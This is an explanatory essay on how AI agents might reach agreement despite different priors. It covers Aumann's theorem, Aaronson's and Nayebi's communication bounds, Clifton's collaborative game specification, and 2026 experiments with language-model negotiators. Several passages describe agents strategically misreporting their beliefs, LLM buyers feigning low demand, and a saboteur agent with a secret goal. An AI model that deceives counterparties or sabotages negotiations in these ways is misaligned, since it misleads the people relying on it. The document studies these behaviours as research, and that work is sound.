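The theorem is therefore useful only if its first condition, a common prior, holds. Game theorists have long argued about whether rational agents must share a prior. Harsanyi, who introduced the idea, thought they should. As Aumann recounts the argument, people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

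In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson gives a version of this argument that he traces to Cowen and Hanson. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling. Before that, they had the same prior, so their apparent priors are really posteriors that reflect different experiences. Tracing the causes back far enough leaves only differences in their genes, and a person who would have held the opposite opinion with different genes has little reason to trust that opinion.

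Hanson made the point more exact in a 2006 paper on the origins of priors. In his model, agents have beliefs about how they got their priors, and each agent's prior must be consistent with those beliefs. If two agents have different priors, each must then believe that its own prior would have been different only if the facts had been different, and that the other's prior varies independently of the facts. Agents that agree closely enough about where their priors came from can't both believe this, so they must have the same prior.

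In a 1995 review of the debate, Stephen Morris replied by comparing priors to tastes. The standard theory of rational choice derives both an agent's utilities and its probabilities from its preferences, and requires only that those preferences be consistent. No one infers from this that all rational people must like the same things, so inferring that they must have the same prior requires some further argument.

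Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the prior may be a fiction. In many models, the agents never go through an earlier stage in which they hold the prior but lack their private information. They have only their present credences, including those about each other, and the theorist invents the earlier stage as a convenient way to describe them. We then can't defend the common prior by asking what the agents should have believed at that stage. Aumann defended the common prior in a reply that year, maintaining that differences in probability should reflect differences in information.

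Dov Samet's 1998 test is one answer to Gul, because it uses only present credences. With finitely many states, the agents' credences fit some common prior unless there is a bet between them that both expect to gain from, whatever evidence they have seen. The parties to the lawsuit fail this test. Suppose the defendant pays the plaintiff 45 if the plaintiff wins, and the plaintiff pays 55 if it loses. At credences of 0.7 and 0.4, each side expects to gain 15 from the bet. So having a common prior restricts what agents can believe now, but the test doesn't show that rational agents must meet this restriction.

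### What the debate implies for trained agents

Hanson's argument is strongest when two agents differ only in their random seed. Suppose two agents with the same network design learn from the same data, but one ends up with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other with 0.4. If the first agent knows that its seed was assigned purely by chance, it can't reasonably treat that seed as evidence for the claim while ignoring the other agent's seed. But seeds probably account for little of the difference between large models from different developers.

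On Harsanyi's view, differences that come from training data are differences in information, so honest agents could in principle remove them by sharing that information. In practice, a network can't list which of its billions of training documents led it to distrust a particular kind of threat, and its developer may want to keep the documents secret. Aaronson's regress also has no obvious end point here. Before training, a network's weights are random and its outputs aren't credences about anything, so there may be no earlier time when the two agents believed the same things.

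Design choices can give an agent a better reason to keep its prior. If a developer chose a design because it had forecast well, the agent has some reason to think that its prior depends on the facts. If a principal instead made its agent optimistic to get better terms, the agent has reason to doubt its prior, but the principal would presumably also train it not to act on that doubt.

Agents that accept Hanson's argument still need a rule for combining their credences. Suppose their credences are 0.99 and 0.5. Averaging them gives 0.745, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 0.91. If each agent used a different one of these rules, they would still be about 0.16 apart.

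Gul's objection applies well to neural networks, because researchers usually reconstruct a network's prior from its answers. If he is right, developers should worry less about whether two agents' priors match and more about whether their present credences match. They could test whether the credences match by offering the agents bets like the one in the lawsuit.

Aumann raised a different reason why agents might not defer to each other. People who respect each other may still disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in working out their posteriors, so their disagreement does not necessarily mean that they lack a common prior. AI agents would have grounds for the same suspicion, because Yamin and colleagues found that language models' probabilities were often inconsistent with one another.

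### Exchanging estimates until they match

For agents that do have a common prior, Aumann's theorem implies eventual agreement but doesn't describe how they reach it. Suppose two agents, A and B, have a coin of unknown bias and initially consider every bias equally likely. Each privately tosses it once. A gets heads, so its credence that the next toss will be heads is 2/3. B gets tails, so its credence is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

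If neither agent knows how often the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough. Suppose A has three heads and a tail, which also gives a credence of 2/3, and B announces 1/3. If B has tossed once and got tails, A's credence should fall to 4/7, or 0.57. If B has tossed four times and got one head, it should fall to 0.5. A has to weigh these possibilities and announce a new credence. B learns more about A's tosses from that announcement, and so on.

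John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this process always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. An example Aumann used for another purpose shows how it works. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and the claim is true in states 1 and 4. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while B's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The true state is 1, so A's credence is 1/2 and B's is 1/3.

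| Announcement | What it rules out | A's credence afterwards | B's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B announces 1/3 | State 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A announces 1/2 | State 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both agents knew each other's credences before either spoke. A knew that the state was 1 or 2, and B's credence is 1/3 in both. B knew A's credence because it is 1/2 in every state. The agents could still disagree because the credences weren't common knowledge. B thought the state might be 3, in which case A wouldn't have known whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1.

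A learns nothing new about the claim from B's announcement, but it changes what B can infer from A's next announcement. If the state were 3, A could now rule out state 4, and its credence would drop to zero. A instead announces 1/2, so B can rule out state 3.

B can draw this inference only if it knows what A would have announced in a state that didn't occur. Aumann assumes that the agents know each other's partitions, and argues that this loses no generality because a full description of a state includes what each agent knows in it. Aaronson points out that without this knowledge the messages would be useless, since neither agent could tell which states a message ruled out. He leaves open how an agent could consider every possible state of both agents' memories, which seems to require more memory than it has. Separately trained networks would have to predict each other's responses across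 many situations, which is much of what was already difficult for them.

The agents must also believe each other's announcements, although a negotiator may gain by misreporting.

Aaronson describes what follows if two agents share a prior and both update correctly. Suppose Alice puts the chance of some event at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his next one to be 90% on average. He may have evidence that takes him above or below that, but she has no reason to expect him to fall short rather than overshoot. An agent that expects its announcement to move its counterpart only part of the way therefore doesn't believe both assumptions hold.

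### How many messages agreement takes

A process that always ends might still take too long to be useful. Aaronson expected to find that this explained why honest people disagree, but he proved nearly the opposite. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the two credences that the agents can tolerate, and let $\delta$ be the chance that they are still further apart than this. Two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their credences get within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

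$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages. In the lawsuit, the parties can settle if their credences differ by no more than 0.2. To get that close with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.04) = 250 messages. For a gap of 0.1, they need at most 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much evidence the agents have.

The proof tracks the average of the squared credence over all the states that the common prior allows. As an agent learns, its credences spread out towards 0 and 1, and this average rises. If there is at least a 10% chance that the agents' credences differ by more than 0.2, each message raises the average by more than 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A squared credence cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 250 such messages.

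The agents can send "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, by comparison with what an outsider would believe after hearing the conversation so far. The number of messages still grows in proportion to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, but the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he did not try to reduce, is 3,072, so 250 messages become 768,000. In some cases the usual method of announcing one's current credence needs almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, while another method he devised, in which the agents deliberately add noise to what they send, needs only two.

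The 90% chance of agreement assumes the agents' shared prior, so the real chance could be much lower if that prior is badly wrong. Aaronson notes that the truth might lie in a few states that both agents consider extremely unlikely, and in that case it's hard to prove anything. An unprecedented crisis between AI agents could well be such a state.

The limit also covers only the number of messages, not the computation needed to produce them. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, so he doesn't consider it practical.

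### Nayebi's procedure for agents with different priors

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) tries to extend Aaronson's result to agents with different priors. The paper treats alignment as requiring people and AI systems to agree on many questions, called tasks. It measures how far apart two agents start by their prior distance, $\nu$. When each agent has a single prior, $\nu$ is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical priors and at most 2. The distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the parties to the lawsuit and 1.2 for the agents with the rigged coins.

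For two agents and one task with $D$ possible states, Nayebi's limit on the number of messages is of order

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior, and the second is the communication needed to agree once the agents have one. The second term is looser than Aaronson's limit by a factor of $1/\delta$. For a gap of 0.2 and a 10% chance of failure, it is 2,500. The first term can be far larger. If a dispute depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a million combinations of answers, and $D$ doubles with each additional question.

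In this procedure, the agents first announce their estimates and rule out states accordingly. Nayebi explained in a June 2026 talk that they continue until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They then all adopt that prior and exchange estimates as in Aaronson's method.

The procedure doesn't make the agents' original priors equal. The prior they adopt only has to fit the credences they have after the first stage. In the example of the rigged coins, suppose A shows its coin to B. B still suspects that someone rigged the coins to differ, but it now knows whether they match, so its prior no longer affects its credence. A's prior therefore fits the credences of both agents, and they adopt it. B then announces a credence of 0 or 1, and A accepts it.

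The limit depends on the number of states because each useful message divides some agent's cells more finely, which can happen at most $D - 1$ times per agent. After $D - 1$ divisions, an agent knows exactly which state is true, so in the worst case the agents agree because they have learned it.

The proof assumes that while agents still disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and rule out a state. This holds under a common prior but can fail without one. If the agents with the rigged coins exchange only estimates, A announces 0.8 and B announces 0.2 whatever they have seen. No message rules out a state, no single prior fits both agents' credences, and the first stage never ends. The parties to the lawsuit, who have no private evidence, would keep disagreeing even if they could send any message. So the limit applies to agents whose messages keep conveying evidence, and it doesn't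 solve the prior selection problem when agents disagree despite having the same evidence.

Nayebi also proves that agreement can't always be cheap. For two agents and one task, the results are:

| Kind of procedure | Bits that some cases require, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Any procedure | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Procedures that end with the agents' beliefs sufficiently closer together than their priors were | $\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
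| Procedures that first build a common prior in this way, with each bit shifting probabilities by a limited factor | $D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The figure for any procedure is small, so a much faster method may exist. The figure that contains $D$ is large only when there are very many states. If we ignore the constant, 20 yes-or-no questions and a prior distance of 0.6 give about 600,000 bits, which software agents could exchange in well under a second. With 40 questions, it is more than 80 gigabytes. All three figures grow in proportion to the number of tasks and to the square of the number of agents. Nayebi concludes that trying to align AI systems with every human value at once is impractical, and recommends agreeing on a short list of values.

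Computation is again a bigger obstacle than communication. Nayebi calculates that two agents imitating ideal Bayesians could need far more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even if they share a prior and accept a gap of 0.5 between their estimates and a 50% chance of failure. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't prove that real agents need anywhere near that many steps.

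Agents that learn about each other's priors by sampling may need about $1/\nu$ samples to notice a difference of size $\nu$. If their priors differ by one part in a million, all of it in the probability of some disaster, they may have to draw around a million samples before the conversation starts. Agents could therefore pass every ordinary test of compatibility and still differ about the rare situation in which one of them issues a serious threat.

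### Agreement based on a track record

Agents can also do without priors if they have a long enough record of predictions and outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a machine learning model who discuss a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see things the model can't, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns giving predictions until these are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then both see the patient's outcome.

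A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Conversation calibration requires slightly more. If the doctor said 0.4 in a given round and the model replied 0.7, the event must happen on 70% of the days with that exchange, and the same must be true for every other pair of numbers and every round. The doctor must meet the same condition when replying to the model.

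If both do, then over a large enough number of days they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other in at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds on all but a share $\delta$ of the days. This matches Aaronson's limit, so a gap of 0.2 on 90% of days again takes at most 250 rounds.

The reason is that a calibrated reply that differs from the previous prediction must be more accurate. On the days when the doctor says 0.4 and the model replies 0.7, the doctor's average squared error is 0.30 and the model's is 0.21. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between their predictions. If the two are still more than 0.2 apart on over 10% of days, each round reduces the average error over all days by more than 0.004, so they can't stay that far apart for more than 250 rounds. The same argument shows that the predictions they agree on are more accurate than the ones either started with,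 which Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee.

Neither party needs to know the other's prior or partition, or even to have a prior. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. This would help the agents with the rigged coins over many tosses. If the coins match half the time, neither A's 0.8 nor B's 0.2 is calibrated, and both estimates would move towards 0.5 as the results accumulated.

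The method needs many cases. If each party rounds its predictions to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible pairs of predictions in each round. Checking each pair against just 25 outcomes would take about 3,000 cases, even if the pairs came up equally often. A hospital, an insurer, or trading agents that settle thousands of small disputes could collect that many, but two agents in a single high-stakes confrontation could not. Collina and colleagues prove a version for a single conversation, but it requires two Bayesians who share a correct prior.

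A record of small disputes might not carry over to a large one either. The guarantee doesn't cover a share $\delta$ of the cases, and those could be any cases, so agents could agree quickly on thousands of routine claims and fail to agree on the few that matter most. The guarantee also requires the parties to see the outcome of every case, but they never learn whether a Threatener would have carried out a threat that worked.

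## Agreeing on a common model when each side may misreport

Agents that share a prior and report honestly can reach agreement by talking. But negotiators often have a reason to misreport, because the terms they get depend on what each side seems to believe. For example, a plaintiff wants its case to look strong, and the target of a threat wants to look sceptical. Any procedure for agreeing on one model of a dispute therefore has to account for both parties wanting to bias it in their own favour.

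### Why rivals can't simply average their credences

The simplest way to merge two credences is to average them. This can work well for forecasters who both want an accurate answer, but it fails between rivals.

In Clifton's threat game, the Target gives in only if its credence that the threat is real exceeds 0.5. Suppose each agent reports its prior that the Threatener can bind itself, and both agree to act on the average. The Threatener's prior is 0.7 and the Target's is 0.6. If both report honestly, the average is 0.65, so the Threatener makes the threat and the Target gives in and loses 5. If the Target instead reports 0.2, the average is 0.45, so the Threatener makes no threat. The Target avoids this loss by understating its prior.

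The Threatener can respond by reporting 1, which raises the average back to 0.6. But if the Target reports 0, the average can't exceed 0.5, whatever the Threatener reports. Every Target above the threshold has the same reason to report 0, so the Threatener learns nothing from the Target's report.

The parties to the lawsuit have a similar incentive to exaggerate. Their credences of 0.7 and 0.4 average 0.55, so the payment on a claim of 100 would be 55. If the plaintiff reports 0.9 instead, the payment rises to 65. Each side gains 5 for every 0.1 it exaggerates in its own favor. If the plaintiff reports 1 and the defendant reports 0, the payment is 50 regardless of how strong the case is.

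Rivals may have to bargain over how to describe a dispute. *Bargaining over a common categorisation* (2015) models two agents that sort things into categories differently and must settle on one scheme. The bargaining is zero-sum if their disagreement is focused but not if it is widespread, though in the widespread case the only equilibrium requires them to give up part of what they initially agreed on.

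### Collaborative game specification

Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes a family of procedures that limit this kind of exaggeration by letting agents reject suspicious reports. Collaborative game specification, or CGS, has five steps:

1. Each agent forms a private model of the situation, including the actions open to each side and the payoffs. If the agent has no explicit model, its developer may be able to extract one from its behaviour.
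2. Each agent reports a model to the other. The report may differ from the private model.
3. Each agent compares the two reports. If they are too far apart, it refuses to continue, and both fall back on whatever they would have done without CGS.
4. If neither refuses, the agents combine the reports by a method they both accept, such as averaging the payoffs.
5. They apply a solution concept, meaning a rule that picks out how to play a game, and play the result. For example, they might choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

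If the model includes uncertainty, the agents agree on a full Bayesian game, with a common prior over each other's private information.

Hypergame theory, which is much older than CGS, studies the differences between players' games that CGS is meant to remove. Clifton notes that other methods of avoiding conflict, such as surrogate goals, also seem to need an explicit model that both agents accept.

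The third step is meant to discourage lying. An agent can't tell directly whether a report is honest, but a report far from its own model is some evidence of a lie. The idea comes from earlier work in game theory, including Robert Gibbons's study of arbitration. Agents would depend less on this rule if they could verify parts of each other's models, but Clifton considers the harder case of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and can't be checked.

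A developer would put CGS into practice by adding it to the strategies that an agent can learn. The agent would then have to learn how to report, when to reject a report, and which combination methods and solutions to accept. An agent that learns by imitation could copy people who use CGS in their negotiations, but those people might have to write down an extremely complicated game. Clifton suggests instead extracting a model from an ordinary trained agent and using a simulator to test different ways of reporting it.

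Extracting a model of the game from an agent's reports could be unreliable with current language models. Yamin and colleagues found that language models' choices reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, so a game model built from what an agent says might not describe the game the agent is actually playing.

### Noisy Chicken

Clifton illustrates CGS with a version of Chicken, in which two agents each stand firm or yield. Each agent most prefers to stand firm while the other yields, and the worst outcome for both is a clash, in which neither yields. In each of the two equilibria that matter here, one agent stands firm and the other yields.

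The agents see slightly different versions of the game. Each observes agent 1's payoff from standing firm while agent 2 yields, but with a random error, $\epsilon_1$ for agent 1 and $\epsilon_2$ for agent 2. They might make such errors because they use different methods to estimate the payoff, even from the same data.

By default, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium with the higher total payoff in the game it sees. A positive error makes that the equilibrium in which agent 1 stands firm, and a negative error makes it the one in which agent 2 does. The four combinations are equally likely:

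| Agent 1's error | Agent 2's error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Agent 1 stands firm and agent 2 yields |
| Negative | Negative | Agent 2 stands firm and agent 1 yields |
| Positive | Negative | Both stand firm and clash |
| Negative | Positive | Both yield |

So they clash in a quarter of plays, although each is following a sensible rule and the errors may be tiny.

With CGS, each agent reports its observation after shifting it by a distortion, $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$, in its own favour. They combine the reports only if

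$$|\epsilon_1 + \delta_1 - \epsilon_2 - \delta_2| < 8\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the errors. They then average the two reported games and play the equilibrium with the higher total payoff. Clifton found the figure of $8\sigma$ by trial and error and would expect real training to search for a better one.

The principals, not the agents, choose the distortions in advance, and this choice is itself a game. Clifton let each principal choose a distortion of 0, $\sigma/3$, $2\sigma/3$ or $\sigma$, with $\sigma = 0.5$, and ran 1,000 replicates to estimate the average payoffs. The principals' game had a single equilibrium, and Clifton compared its payoffs with those of default play.

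A numerical example shows how the gains and the temptation to exaggerate arise. Suppose an agent gets 3 if it stands firm while the other yields, 1 if it yields while the other stands firm, 2 if both yield, and −8 if both stand firm and clash. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

By default, each agent gets −0.5 on average. If both use CGS honestly, exactly one of them stands firm, each does so half the time, and each agent's average rises to 2. If only agent 1 exaggerates, by the maximum amount $\sigma$, it gets its preferred equilibrium 76% of the time instead of 50%. Its average rises to 2.52 and agent 2's falls to 1.48. Agent 2's principal therefore has the same reason to exaggerate. When both exaggerate by $\sigma$, the distortions cancel and each agent gets 2 again.

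In this version, the $8\sigma$ rule does almost nothing to prevent lying. Honest reports would be that far apart about once in 65 million plays, and fully exaggerated ones about once in 90,000. The exaggeration stays small because the principals can't choose a distortion larger than $\sigma$, a limit that real principals wouldn't have.

The agents would also average 2 if they agreed to toss a coin to decide who yields, so the benefit here doesn't come from pooling information either. Reports become more useful when one equilibrium is actually better than the other and each agent has some evidence about which one.

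### Why some refusals must remain

Suppose the principals in this example can choose any distortion. If the agents never refused, the principal that exaggerated more would usually get its way, so neither would have a reason to stop increasing its exaggeration. With the $8\sigma$ rule, there is an equilibrium in which each exaggerates by about $2.75\sigma$. Exaggerating more would win a principal more of the accepted cases but cause too many refusals.

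In that equilibrium, the agents fail to agree on a common model in about 4% of plays and fall back on their default strategies. The reports are furthest apart when each agent's error favours itself, so these are also the plays where the default strategies are most likely to clash, and about 96% of them end that way. The overall clash rate still falls from 25% to less than 4%, and each agent's average payoff is 1.63.

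A looser rule wouldn't reduce refusals. If the agents tolerated a difference of $12\sigma$, each principal would increase its exaggeration to about $4.75\sigma$, and the reports would be too far apart just as often. With a stricter limit of about $2.5\sigma$, both principals could do best by having their agents report honestly. But honest agents also make errors, so their reports would be too far apart about 7% of the time, and about half of those refusals would end in a clash.

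Clifton draws the same general conclusion. Under this simple version of CGS, agents have to refuse sometimes to keep each other honest, so in equilibrium there is always some chance that they won't agree on a model.

Refusing is also hard to make credible. Once the reports are in, both agents would usually do better by accepting them than by risking a clash. But if a principal let its agent relent at that point, the other side could exaggerate freely. The agents therefore have to refuse now and then, and the principals would need to show each other that their agents will do so.

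### What the principals must already agree on

In noisy Chicken, both principals know that their agents' models contain errors and agree on how large those errors tend to be, so each would rather use the average than its own agent's model. But in the lawsuit, the plaintiff still expects 60 from a trial, so it has no reason to accept 55 just because it is the average. A principal has no reason to use CGS if it trusts its own agent's model and thinks the other side's is biased.

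Clifton makes a similar point more formally, treating the choice of which agents to deploy as a Bayesian game between the principals. The prior in this game is the distribution of private models that the training environments produce. CGS is worthwhile if some pair of CGS strategies is an equilibrium of the game, does better than any equilibrium of the default strategies, and usually leads to a common model. But the principals have to share this prior, and the game will generally have many equilibria, so the principals face the prior selection problem too. Clifton also assumes that both principals train on the same distribution of environments and that the agents later face situations from that distribution, which Clifton calls extremely unrealistic.

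The problem may still be easier to solve at the developers' level. Two developers could exchange test environments and measure how much their agents' models usually differ, long before any particular dispute gives them a reason to skew the results. Those measurements would be less informative about kinds of dispute that neither developer had simulated.

A shared model can also make things worse. The agents may agree on an accurate model in which conflict sometimes happens in equilibrium, for instance because each side hides its strength or because one mistakes an accident for an attack. Or they may agree on a wrong model. In Clifton's example, two agents underestimate how often warning systems falsely report a nuclear launch. They might put their weapons on sensitive triggers, wrongly believing that this will almost never lead to a launch. If they had disagreed about false alarms, at least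 one of them might have been more careful.

Clifton also worries that CGS could change how an agent behaves outside negotiations. Training for CGS may give an agent components that build a model of the world, specify a utility function and maximise that function. If the agent starts using these components for everything, it could become dangerous in the ways researchers associate with unrestricted maximisers. Clifton therefore wants CGS to be "alignment-preserving", meaning that adding it doesn't make an agent more likely to pursue the wrong goals. CGS should also preserve other safety properties, such as myopia, which means considering only the near-term results of actions.

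### What talk achieves between language-model agents

Four experiments from 2026 test abilities that language-model agents would need for CGS. They show what happens when agents talk, learn about each other and try to act on an agreement. None gives the two sides conflicting priors, so they can't show how often such conflicts cause bargaining to fail. All four used models that are now well behind the best available.

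Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models buy resources from a common pool. Each agent could see only its own projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then chose their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for a resource exceeded the pool's supply, both got nothing that round.

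The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, and they varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive games, the best joint result was about half the sum of what each agent could have earned with the pool to itself.

Exchanging messages raised the agents' joint efficiency, which is their combined reward as a share of the best possible. In the most competitive games, joint efficiency was 18.0% without messages and 63.2% with them. Messages also raised it from 56.8% to 87.2% when the agents' goals were fully compatible, because the agents still had to choose among several good plans. All the games without messages were between two copies of the same model.

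Yao and colleagues then tested whether the remaining losses came from hidden information. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, they showed both agents all the projects before the conversation began. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and the agents overdrew the pool in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%. But the agents reached the best joint result no more often, in 50.0% of rounds compared with 52.9%. They also became more likely to repeat a poor division from the previous round.

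These agents had something close to the common model that CGS is meant to produce, and each could have solved it alone. They still had trouble with the last step, settling on a solution and carrying it out. One frequent problem was agreeing on a division and then submitting purchases that didn't match it. This happened in 14.8% of rounds when the projects were hidden and 13.8% when both agents could see them, based on a language model's labels of the transcripts. An agent that forgets or abandons its side of an agreement can cause a clash even if the common model is perfect.

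Mixed pairs of models often did better than identical ones when competition was strongest:

| Pair | Rounds overdrawn | Joint efficiency | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
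| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

The mixed pairs did better because they overdrew less, not because they found the best division more often. This may be because two copies of a model tend to go for the same resources, just as two agents with the same habits might both stand firm in Chicken. The advantage shrank when goals conflicted less, and GPT-5 mini paired with Qwen reached 77.4% efficiency, compared with 85.6% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

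These results suggest that being more alike doesn't necessarily help two agents bargain, at least when they have to make different choices. They provide little evidence about priors, though, because the models differed in many ways and the researchers didn't measure what the models believed about each other.

### Bargaining with a stated prior

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of priors. It reports 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but the seller knew only the probabilities. The prompts gave both sides the seller's prior, the costs and prices, and how quickly each side's profits lost value with delay.

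The researchers compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with ideal Bayesian bargainers. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, between copies of the same model, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gains before losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers. After losses from delay, they kept only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the ideal bargainers.

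Sellers that made the first offer tended not to test which kind of buyer they faced. They proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the 40 units that suit a low-demand buyer and the 80 that suit a high-demand one. An ideal seller would make an offer that suits only one kind of buyer, so that the reply shows which kind it is facing.

A buyer with high demand can get a better price by pretending to have low demand. Judging by the agents' private reasoning, high-demand buyers tried this in about 14% of their turns, while low-demand buyers almost never pretended to have high demand. High-demand buyers tried it least when they were impatient, although that is when the theory gives them the most reason to.

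In one part of the study, Liang and Xu changed the seller's prior that demand was high, with an impatient buyer and a patient seller. A seller that expects high demand should bargain harder, so the buyer's share of the gains should fall as the prior rises:

| Models | Buyer's share at a prior of 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 31.1% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 28.1% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
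| Alibaba's Qwen | 72.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| All nine | 44.2% | 40.2% | 37.1% |

Gemini and GPT responded as expected, but Qwen hardly responded. Principals could agree on a common prior and write it into both prompts, but it might still have little effect on one of the agents.

Both sides always saw the same prior, so the study doesn't show what happens when priors conflict. The researchers could test this with a small change to the prompts, telling the seller that the chance of high demand is 0.7 and telling the buyer that the seller thinks it is 0.3. The buyer would then expect better terms than the seller was willing to offer, and the number of extra rounds or failed deals would measure the effect of the buyer's mistake.

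Liang and Xu found that principals can gain by misdescribing their own situation. Both prompts stated how patient each side was, so each agent took the other's stated patience as fact. When the seller's profits actually lost 30% of their value each round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompts gave the loss as 10%. This is like a distortion in CGS that the other side never questions. The study held the buyer's stated patience fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if both principals exaggerated.

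### Knowing the other side without using the knowledge

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents mostly failed to exploit what they learned about each other, which would make honest reports less dangerous. A buyer and a seller, both run by the model Qwen3-235B, negotiated over ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

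Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably help them. When only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Telling agents to name something to demand for each concession didn't make the final deals more efficient. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' preferences did.

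A buyer facing such a seller would have had good reason to reveal its preferences honestly. Principals shouldn't rely on this, because a developer that trained its agent to bargain harder could quickly make honesty a disadvantage again. The experiment also concerned the agents' preferences rather than their credences, and revealing a credence about a threat may be riskier than revealing a preference for fast delivery.

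An agent that uses CGS also has to judge whether to believe a report, and past dealings could help. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over a series of projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried those ratings into the next game.

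The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but without instructions on how to use their trust scores, they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. With explicit guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. So an agent that has identified a liar may still treat its reports like anyone else's unless the developer gives it a rule for rejecting them.

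## Agreeing on the agents' learning algorithms before deployment

Agents in a dispute have reasons to misreport what they believe. Their principals could avoid relying on these reports by agreeing in advance on how both agents will form credences and act on them. In the most complete version of this idea in Clifton's 2020 post, the principals agree on the agents' entire learning algorithms.

### The learning game

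Clifton treats the choice of agents as a game between the principals. Each principal deploys one agent, all at the same time, and the agents then act for them indefinitely. A principal's move in this game is a learning algorithm $\sigma_i$, which gives the agent's action $A_i^t$ for every history of observations $H_i^t$ it might have:

$$A_i^t = \sigma_i(H_i^t)$$

For example, the algorithm might use the history to estimate a model of the world, including the other agents, and then choose the plan with the highest expected reward. A principal's payoff, $V_i(\sigma)$, is its total expected long-run reward, with later rewards discounted, when the agents use the set of algorithms $\sigma$. Clifton assumes that each agent has exactly the same goals as its principal, so any failure comes from how the agents interact.

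The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if no principal could gain by deploying a different one while the others keep theirs:

$$V_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } \sigma_i'$$

The idea comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004). They objected that most research on learning in games assumed that all agents use the same learning rule, although different designers have no reason to choose the same one. Their definition is stricter than Clifton's because the inequality must hold in every game the agents might be playing, so the designers don't need a prior over games.

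Brafman and Tennenholtz give an algorithm that achieves this for two agents who play the same unknown game many times. The agents first try every combination of actions, which takes nine rounds if each has three actions. This shows them all the payoffs, so they can compute an equilibrium and play it from then on. If there are several equilibria, both agents use the same built-in rule to choose one. If one agent departs from this plan, the other plays to keep the deviator's payoff low.

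The method requires each agent to see the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show why with two games that look identical to player 1. In the first, the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 9. In the second, it gives them 1 and 500. If player 2 behaves in the first game as if it were the second, the payoffs are 1 and 10. Player 2 gains 1 by pretending and player 1 loses 5, so no pair of algorithms meets their definition for both games. With private information, player 1 again needs a prior over which game it is in.

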